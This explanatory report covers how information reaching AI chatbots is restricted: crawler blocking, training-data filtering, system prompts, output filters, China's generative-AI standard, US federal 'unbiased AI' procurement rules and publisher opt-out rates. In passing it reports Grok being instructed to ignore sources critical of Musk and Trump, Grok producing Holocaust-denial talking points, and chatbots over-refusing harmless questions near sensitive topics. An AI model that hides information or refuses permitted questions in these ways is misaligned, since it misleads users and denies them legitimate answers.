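# Restricting what AI models can learn and say: government rules, publisher blocks and data filtering

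## How a language model gets its information, and where that can be restricted

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that people use through a chat window. A model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing, and many parties want to influence what that collection contains and what the finished model does with it. A newspaper may block the programs that gather web pages for AI companies. An AI company may remove papers on dangerous viruses from the collection before training, or instruct its chatbot to avoid a subject, and a government may demand that it do either.

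These limits act at different points between the original text and the model's answer. Some keep information from reaching the model, while others only keep it out of the answer. This difference determines how easily a user can get around a limit, and often whether the user notices it.

Suppose a transport minister resigns in March 2026. Every news outlet reports the resignation in a sentence or two, but only one newspaper, the *Courier*, explains why: the minister had steered a port contract to a brother-in-law, and two officials had objected in writing. The *Courier* blocks AI crawlers. Some months later, a user asks a chatbot why the minister resigned.

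### From web page to training text

AI companies gather web text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. They also use text gathered by others, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU's AI Act, lists both. OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, supplied pages collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. Other text came from business partners, unnamed private suppliers, hired professionals, ChatGPT users whose settings allow it, and OpenAI's earlier models.

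Websites usually object to crawling through robots.txt, a file they use to ask named crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary. A site can also block crawlers with a bot-protection service such as Cloudflare or Akamai, and OpenAI tells advertisers to check that service when its crawlers cannot get through. The *Courier* relies on robots.txt. OpenAI says that GPTBot respects the file and that it also applies a site's GPTBot setting, where it can find one, to public datasets, so blocking GPTBot can also exclude copies made by other organizations' crawlers.

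According to Anthropic, a site that blocks ClaudeBot, the company's training crawler, signals that its future material should stay out of training. That wording does not cover pages already collected. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a fully open Swiss model, describes a stricter rule, under which the developers also drop earlier crawls of a site's pages if the site later opts out.

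Copying leaves a larger gap, because a robots.txt file applies to a web address and not to copies of the information elsewhere. If a blogger retells the *Courier*'s story, including the brother-in-law and the letters, only the blog's settings govern that text. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with images. Some datasets record only the address of the hosting service and not of the page where the picture appeared, so the researchers could not apply the page owner's wishes for those datasets.

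Between crawling and training, the developer decides what to keep. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published its whole procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026), identified the language of web pages, filtered them by address, cleaned them line by line, filtered them for quality, removed personal data and then deleted duplicates. The team also graded 7.75 billion documents for quality and sorted them into 24 topics. A developer can use labels like these to drop a broad subject with a short query, but would need a more precise method to find every passage about one port contract. Removing chosen documents or passages before the model learns from them is called data filtering, and experiments are needed to determine how well it works.

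Filtering removes plenty of text for reasons unrelated to its subject. For much of their multilingual data, Xu and colleagues keep only the 10% of documents in each language that a classifier rates highest. This could remove an article on a port contract even if nobody objected to it.

Someone can also restrict what a model learns by flooding the supply with text rather than leaving text out. Suppose the ministry publishes several hundred articles, through outlets it controls, that blame the resignation on ill health. The training data now repeats the health story throughout and never mentions the contract, although nobody has deleted anything. Removing duplicates reduces the number of identical copies, but reworded ones may well remain. Developers add text on a far larger scale, mostly for ordinary reasons such as teaching mathematics. Of the 22 trillion tokens (words and word pieces) in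 the main *K2-Horizon* collection, about 10 trillion are synthetic, meaning that software wrote them.

A user sees none of this. The answer is just thinner than it might have been, or wrong.

### What the weights hold, and what the model declines to say

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the right token slightly more likely. *K2-Horizon* explains that this stage gives the model most of its knowledge. The model usually learns a fact well if it appears in many documents, but may not learn it at all if it appears only once.

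The model's information therefore includes the fact that the minister resigned, because every outlet reported it, but not the contract. If a user asks why the minister resigned, the model may respond that it doesn't have the reason. It may also guess, and the guess could be right, because ministers resign for a fairly short list of reasons.

A developer can let a model learn the facts in a text while limiting how much of the wording it memorises. Xu and colleagues use a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves out a random subset of tokens when training the model to predict text, so that it does not memorise passages word for word. If the *Courier* had let the crawlers in, a model trained this way could have learned about the brother-in-law without being able to recite the article.

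Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. The K2 Team lets the model attempt tasks in simulated settings and reinforces the attempts that succeed, while Xu and colleagues tune the smaller of their two models towards a published charter of principles. At this stage a developer can also teach refusal, in which the model's own answer declines a request. The result is silence, meaning that the model has the information but does not give it. If the weights lack the information, the model's state is ignorance. The two can look the same from outside, since "I don't have details on that" fits either.

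A developer's documentation can sometimes show whether a model lacks information or is withholding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available by invitation only. If Fable declines to answer a question that Mythos answers, Fable is withholding the information, because the underlying model is the same. Developers can also try to remove particular knowledge by altering a trained model until the model no longer shows that knowledge, which researchers call unlearning.

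The type of information matters as much as the stage at which it is restricted. The reason for the minister's resignation is a fact that fits in one sentence, so a single sentence is enough to restore it. Practical know-how, such as getting a difficult laboratory procedure to work, is spread across many documents and many small steps, so a single leaked page restores less of it. No document contains the opinion that the minister deserved to go in the way that the *Courier*'s article contains the contract, and a model could arrive at that opinion from general material on ministers and corruption. Deleting text therefore seems poorly suited to restricting opinions, and post-training and instructions are more obvious places to do it.

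### Instructions, search and filters around the model

Once a model is in service, its operator (the company that runs the chatbot) can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The Claude Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026, published by Anthropic as *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), rules out help with weapons and malicious code and calls for equal treatment of politicians on every side. On contested political topics, Claude "needn't deny having opinions, but can decline to share them", which leaves open whether it has any.

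The same prompt also supplies facts. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The suspension happened after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic added a notice about it to the prompt and says there that the model has no other source for this information.

An operator can also use a prompt to hide information. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Users found the instruction because xAI lets them see its system prompts. Grok's answers alone would have given them little evidence of it.

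Other published prompts are incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its public prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to unpublished instructions from Anthropic, which included guidance on web search. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the rules had to come from somewhere other than the public prompt.

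Web search is the most common form of retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model while it answers. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot for training, and a site can block one without blocking the other. Anthropic likewise uses Claude-SearchBot for search and ClaudeBot for training. If the *Courier* blocks only the training crawlers, the model doesn't learn from its articles, but the chatbot can still find them through search and answer correctly. If the paper also blocks the search crawlers, ChatGPT leaves it out of search answers, except for navigational links.

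The remaining case is a user who gives the chatbot the article's address. Anthropic lets sites refuse Claude-User, its fetcher for such requests. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its own equivalent, ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. Before 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation also applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The *Courier* could therefore disallow both fetchers in its robots.txt file, and ChatGPT-User might still open the page.

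The last place to restrict information is outside the model, where output-blocking software stops a question or deletes an answer. The user might see an error message or an answer from another model. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a question, for example, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers it instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average and concedes that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. Some interventions are harder to spot, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's June 2026 system card about limiting the model's effectiveness on requests related to building frontier language models.

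### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends or nearly ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, but according to the training summary, OpenAI crawled the web until about May and collected some data as late as 6 August. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026, while Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions data from as late as July. These dates need not conflict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the training data cutoff separately. The latest data may be practice tasks that contain no news, and coverage of any event keeps growing for months after it happens.

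*Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, can be far from the reported one. It attributed the gap to older text in new Common Crawl releases and to problems with removing duplicates. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reported that Claude 3 Opus, an older model, gave its cutoff as 2021, while Anthropic stated August 2023 and the benchmark measured breaks in the model's knowledge at April and August 2023.

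If the resignation had happened in October 2026, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Opus 5 would have it in its weights, even though no one restricted the information, because their training ended before then. The cutoff limits only the weights, so a chatbot with web search can still read that morning's papers. Anthropic has Claude send users to web search for questions such as who holds an office now. A newspaper that wants to keep its reporting on recent events out of a chatbot's answers therefore gains far more by blocking the search crawler than by blocking the training crawler.

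### When the user pastes in the article

If the user copies the *Courier*'s article into the chat and asks again, the article becomes in-context information, which the model reads during the conversation regardless of what its weights contain.

| Restriction | Effect | What the user sees at first | After pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Courier* blocks training crawlers | Ignorance of the details | A vague answer or a guess | Fails |
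| The developer filters out the story | Ignorance | The same | Fails |
| The ministry floods the web with the health story | Ignorance of the real reason | A confident wrong answer | Probably fails, though the model may present both accounts |
| The *Courier* blocks search crawlers | Ignorance, unless another site retells the story | An answer that draws on other outlets | Fails |
| The developer trains the model to refuse the topic | Silence | A polite refusal | May hold |
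| The operator forbids the topic in the system prompt | Silence | A refusal or a change of subject | May hold |
| The operator blocks any answer with the minister's name | Silence | An error or a missing answer | Holds until the user leaves out the name |

A model that lacks a fact can get it from a few hundred words of text. A refusal or a filter on its answers holds up better here, because it responds to the subject regardless of where the information came from. Rules about wording make little difference. Willison found a new instruction that stops Fable 5.1 from reproducing passages of articles, but the model offers to describe or analyse the work instead, and a description is enough for a user who wants the information.

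The test makes the block look weaker than it is for most people, because the user in the test already has the article. Someone who has never heard of the port contract has nothing to paste and no reason to go looking. The block can therefore still keep most people from learning why the minister left, even if a determined reader can get around it immediately.

Researchers can use several kinds of evidence to study how these limits work in practice. Laws and contracts record what restrictions someone demanded. Researchers can also count the websites that block crawlers and search training datasets for particular texts, but neither method shows what a model retained. Training experiments can show this by comparing models trained on a text with models trained without it. Tests of released chatbots show what users get, but often not whether a chatbot lacks information or is withholding it.

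## What laws and government contracts require of AI models

China and the United States both have written requirements for language models' answers, but they enforce them differently. In China, a company must satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public. The US federal government puts its requirements in the contracts under which it buys AI.

Some of these rules are subject restrictions, which limit a topic or a kind of know-how regardless of the position taken on it. Others are viewpoint restrictions, which limit one position and allow the rest. Readers can usually tell from a rule's wording which kind its drafters wanted, but not whether models follow it. Even a rule with heavy penalties may have had no effect on models' answers.

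### China: permission before launch

China's main regulation is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It does not apply to a university or company that develops a model without offering it to that public.

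Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and lists forbidden content. Some of the bans, such as those on promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, would be familiar in many countries. Others protect the state by forbidding content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image plainly restricts viewpoints, because it can block criticism of the country but not praise.

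The same regulation covers every stage from training data to the model's answers. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and work to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. If they discover illegal content in their service, Article 14 requires them to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and prosecutors can act if there is a crime. When a foreign chatbot breaks the rules, the internet regulator asks other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

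Article 17 also requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Services must register before they launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025.

### The Chinese test, in numbers

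"Core Socialist Values" is too vague for engineers to implement. The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

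An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider then has to meet these thresholds:

| Check | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of a source, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
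| Manual check of filtered training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software check of filtered training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly updates |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 in the test | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 in the test | At least 95% refused |
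| Questions the model must answer | 500 in the bank, 300 in the test | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so they have a weaker status.

The 5% rule applies to whole sources, and a source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. Suppose a Chinese developer samples the *Courier*, the newspaper from the earlier example, and judges 6% of the articles to be unlawful. The developer must then exclude the entire paper, including its lawful articles. If the figure is 4%, the developer can include the paper but must filter out the unlawful articles.

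The standard allows up to 160 forbidden items in a manual check of 4,000, so material about a widely reported event could probably remain in the training text after filtering. The standard makes forbidden material scarcer, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the model is ignorant of it.

The standard has two more provisions on training text that have little to do with Article 4's list. A developer that uses foreign text, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. Developers may not collect pages that a site's robots.txt file closes to crawlers. An assessor samples 100 items from the text a developer has gathered itself and expects to find none that someone had barred the developer from collecting.

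Providers can use keyword lists to filter training text and to spot forbidden questions from users, and providers must suspend users who keep asking such questions. Models that run on a phone or laptop need a keyword library or something similar to review their answers. The lists are not public, but CEIAS thinks they probably include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. If so, a filter that relies on keywords alone restricts the whole subject even where the law targets a viewpoint, because a match on "Tiananmen" removes text that defends the government's conduct as well as text that condemns it.

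The standard's bank of questions that a model must answer has to include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other topics. A provider therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without generating content that falls under any of the 31 risks. The standard reserves refusal for "obviously extreme" questions and obvious attempts to draw out forbidden content. The standard is mainly a viewpoint restriction because it requires an acceptable answer to every other question.

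The 90% test also applies to the model's raw output, before any other software has processed it. A provider therefore can't train a candid model and rely on output blocking to pass. It has to change the model's own behaviour, most likely in post-training. When a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, some of the effect should remain in the weights, even for users who aren't subject to Chinese law.

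It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. CEIAS argues that it is more than advisory because registration depends on it, and the standard's introduction mentions filing and registration as one of its uses. But providers assemble the question banks, and CEIAS suspects that companies write the must-answer questions themselves. If so, a company could choose easy questions, pass, and sell a chatbot that still refuses many harmless questions close to a sensitive topic. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, add that competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

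### The United States: conditions on what the government buys

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, and it applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

The administration argues that developers have built an ideology into their models, making the answers less accurate. The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so would stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is the strongest, because a picture that gets the Founding Fathers wrong is inaccurate whatever the viewer's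 politics. The third concerns a moral judgement that historical records can't settle.

Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is thin or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

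Under that exception, a model can give the best case for a wealth tax to a user who asks for it. The exception also allows a judgement that nobody asked for, as long as the user can easily find out that it is there. The order tells the budget office to let vendors show this by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its test results or other documents.

On a plain reading, a vendor could sell a slanted model if it disclosed the slant. Grok's former instruction about sources on Musk and Trump might have satisfied the neutrality principle, because users could read it, while failing the truth-seeking one.

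The order applies to a model's behaviour and answers. It does not require developers to remove text from training, and the word "intentionally" seems to exclude a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. The neutrality principle is worded to treat all ideologies alike, but the order names only DEI, and it lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that DEI was the main target, according to Axios's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. The order's purpose is therefore closer to a viewpoint restriction than its general wording suggests.

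### From principles to paperwork

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The memo, M-26-04, is dated 11 December 2025 and comes from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", and, as Axios noticed, "woke" appears only in citations of the order's title.

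Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For riskier uses, an agency can ask for more, including system prompts, the kinds of answers that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would include changes made to meet the Chinese standard.

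The law firm Crowell pointed out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. Vendors have to supply information, and agencies decide whether it is enough. Vought discourages agencies from demanding model weights. He exempts models under free open-source licences, AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration, and national security systems, although he encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

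Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor's contract if it refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, that vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

### What agencies wrote into their contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The three that acted later in the year made noticeably different demands.

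The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a complete contract clause. Under this clause, a model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The order's exception for judgements that users can readily see appears in the letter's definitions but not in the clause. The rule on default answers also isn't limited to deliberate bias. A contractor could therefore break the clause with a bias that it didn't intend and has fully disclosed.

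The Energy clause also calls for testing, including "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. For example, an evaluator might ask a model whether a Republican senator should resign over a misused expense account, ask the same question about a Democrat, and compare the answers. The contractor must repeat its evaluation every year. If the department finds a material failure, the contractor gets time to fix it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure against the contractor's reputation or seek to end the contract. The letter doesn't cover the department's management and operating contracts, because officials found it hard to apply the policy to research.

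The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, first proposed similar language, then retreated from it. According to the law firm WSGR, the GSA's first draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet the two principles and would have licensed the government to use the system for any lawful government purpose. The agency published a revised draft in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the complaints of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies.

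The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias.

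GSA still kept considerable power for the government. It can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also overrides the vendor's own terms of service where they conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Most of the neutrality duty is gone from the contractor's promises, but the government can still test for neutrality. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so a formal rulemaking with public comment still has to follow.

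The Pentagon took the opposite approach in the same week. In a memo of 20 October, its contracting chief John Tenaglia told the armed services that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template language to "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to promise one agency neutral default answers, promise another reasonable efforts at accuracy, and accept terms drafted by a contracting officer at a third.

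### The critics' reply

Civil liberties groups object to the principles themselves. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove them from its June draft. According to EPIC's summary (2026), the groups argued that nobody has defined "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" in a way that a developer could implement or measure, so the government would use its own benchmarks to decide what counts as compliance. A developer that fears losing a contract and having to pay for its system's removal might adjust its model to suit whichever administration is in office. GSA dropped most of the wording the groups disliked but kept the government's right to choose the tests.

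Prompt-pair tests partly address this objection, because an evaluator doesn't have to define objectivity to check whether a model treats two senators alike. The tests are less useful when one side of a question has stronger evidence, because an accurate model should then treat the two sides differently, and someone has to decide how differently.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomes the aim of nonpartisan AI but objects that Vought's memo has too little enforcement. The memo lets vendors assess their own products. User complaints usually go to the vendor, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The leeway on existing contracts is a large gap because most major developers already had federal contracts when the memo came out.

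Hickok's main example is Grok. A coalition that includes her organisation told the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". In March 2026 Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people use, and Hickok wrote that the administration had imposed no such repercussions.

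Hickok also argues that language models cannot determine whether a statement is true. This goes too far, since a chatbot with web search can compare a statement with published sources. Her point about enforcement doesn't depend on that argument and fits the civil liberties groups' complaint better than it first appears to. If nobody has defined the standard and officials choose when to apply it, they can enforce it only against vendors they dislike.

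### Other governments, and requests without a public text

Some government rules about AI models don't dictate what the models may say. OpenAI's disclosure under the EU's AI Act, for example, concerns training text and doesn't restrict any subject or viewpoint. Governments can also act against a whole product. Hickok mentions a European investigation of xAI and the removal of Grok from the market in parts of Asia. Withdrawing a chatbot removes all its answers, good or bad, but leaves the model unchanged.

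A government can also ask a company directly for a change, which may leave no public record. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content moderation, reported in July 2026 that language models are more likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. To find out how often governments ask companies for changes, it also sent freedom-of-information requests that year to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

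Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026) that the Board asked agencies whether they had sought users' prompts or models' replies, told companies to produce or withhold particular information, or asked for a model to promote or avoid an opinion or factual claim. The Board also asked for the legal basis, data and examples. No agency supplied the information, so the Board counts all the requests as declined.

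Every agency asked in Brazil and Germany said it had no such information or no relevant policy, as did three of the four in India, Britain's Home Office and the British communications regulator, Ofcom. South Africa's communications department sent no formal response. Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, and did not reply after the Board narrowed it. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal. London's Metropolitan Police said it had no policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding anything else, partly on national security grounds.

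These replies are weak evidence either way. An agency that holds no information may never have contacted an AI company, or an official may have phoned one and kept no record. A refusal on grounds of trade secrets or national security is more suggestive of a request to alter a chatbot's answers, but an agency can give those reasons without having made one.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also has a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, which allows it to tell the affected user unless the law forbids it. But Asare-Kyei found almost no information on the substance of governments' dealings with these companies. The agencies' replies and the companies' figures probably wouldn't reveal whether an official had asked a developer to soften its chatbot's answers about, for example, a minister's resignation.

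## What happens when publishers shut AI companies out

The Chinese and American rules mostly concern models' output, while publishers try to limit the text that models can access. Most publishers start with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask named crawlers to stay away.

The file dates from 1994, when site owners wanted a way to turn away badly behaved crawlers, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. A crawler that respects the file requests it first, then follows the rules listed under its own name. The *Courier*, the newspaper in the earlier example, needs two lines to close its whole site to OpenAI's training crawler: "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". Those lines don't affect any other crawler, so the paper has to know the name of each one it wants to keep out.

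OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training, for search and for pages that a user asks about, so a publisher can block one and allow the others. Google and Microsoft give publishers less choice. Microsoft's Copilot relies on Bingbot, the crawler behind the Bing search engine, so a publisher that wants to stay out of Copilot has to leave Bing too, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). Google lets sites opt out of its Gemini chatbot by blocking a separate name, Google-Extended. But Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that publishers could not leave Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, without affecting their visibility in search, and that Britain's competition regulator wanted this to change.

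In the European Union, a robots.txt file can also have legal effect. Copyright law there allows text and data mining of anything a person can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", usually with a line in robots.txt. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

A publisher that doesn't trust crawlers to obey its instructions can have its server refuse any request that carries a crawler's name, or pay a company such as Cloudflare to do so. A crawler can get past this block by using a different name. A paywall doesn't necessarily keep crawlers out either. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Canada's major publishers are suing as well.

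Other publishers sell access. OpenAI had signed 17 licensing deals with news companies by February 2025, the last with the Guardian's owner. Such deals often give the AI company the articles directly, so it doesn't need to crawl the site. They also make access uneven. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so one chatbot may have access to a story that its competitor can't use.

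### How many sites block

Most websites do not block AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot in September 2025, while 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, which opens pages at a user's request. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

Ordinary sites block even less. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, the public web archive, so they may leave out sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda checked against a random sample of all registered Slovak domains and found that the Common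 Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Many website owners probably didn't decide to opt out of AI training themselves. Software companies that host websites often write the robots.txt file for their customers, and defaults set by these companies account for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones. A shopkeeper whose site runs on the e-commerce platform Shoptet, for example, may have opted out without knowing it. Lawenda found that 60% to 95% of a hosting company's sites opt out when that is the default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch the opt-out on.

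A setting meant to keep out AI crawlers can also restrict more or less than the site's owner expects. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) lists the ten crawlers that the website builder Squarespace disallowed when a customer disabled "Artificial Intelligence Crawlers". The list included both GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, so a customer who objected only to training also asked OpenAI not to open pages for its users. It left out ClaudeBot, Anthropic's current training crawler.

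News publishers block far more often, and usually on purpose. In a factsheet for the Reuters Institute, Richard Fletcher looked at the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of those sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, less than five months after the company explained how to do it. The figure was 79% in the United States and 20% in both Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked more often (57%) than outlets that began online (31%).

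The most detailed later count is *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, by BuzzStream, a digital PR company whose customers want to appear in AI answers. Of the leading British and American news sites it examined, 62% blocked GPTBot, 49% blocked OpenAI's search crawler and 40% blocked ChatGPT-User. The most frequently blocked crawler was CCBot, at 75%. Only 14% of sites blocked every AI crawler on BuzzStream's list, and 18% blocked none.

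### Is the open part of the web a fair sample?

If reliable newspapers block AI crawlers and unreliable ones don't, a model that learns from the open web could end up with worse training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this pattern in 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers grade outlets for political leaning and factual reporting. They found that 55.4% of outlets with a high grade for factual reporting block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low grade.

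Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found much the same. Among reputable news sites, 60.0% completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The gap has widened since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%. Popularity explains some of the gap, because large sites block more and reputable sites tend to be larger, but the difference persists among less popular sites. Both teams used the same organisation's ratings, so their findings aren't fully independent, but moderate errors in the ratings wouldn't remove a gap this large.

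The evidence on political leaning is weaker because the result depends on how leaning is measured. By the reviewers' labels, 58.0% of neutral outlets block GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones, which suggests a large advantage for the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,200 websites by audience, using the links that registered Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. By that measure, strongly Democratic and strongly Republican sites block GPTBot at nearly the same rate (7.3% and 7.0%), compared with 18.5% of sites in between.

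So the left-right gap depends on the method, while the gap between the centre and the edges appears with both methods. Individual outlets don't fit a left-right pattern well either. In BuzzStream's list, Fox News and GB News block nothing, but the Telegraph and the Daily Mail, both conservative British papers, block crawlers for training and for live answers.

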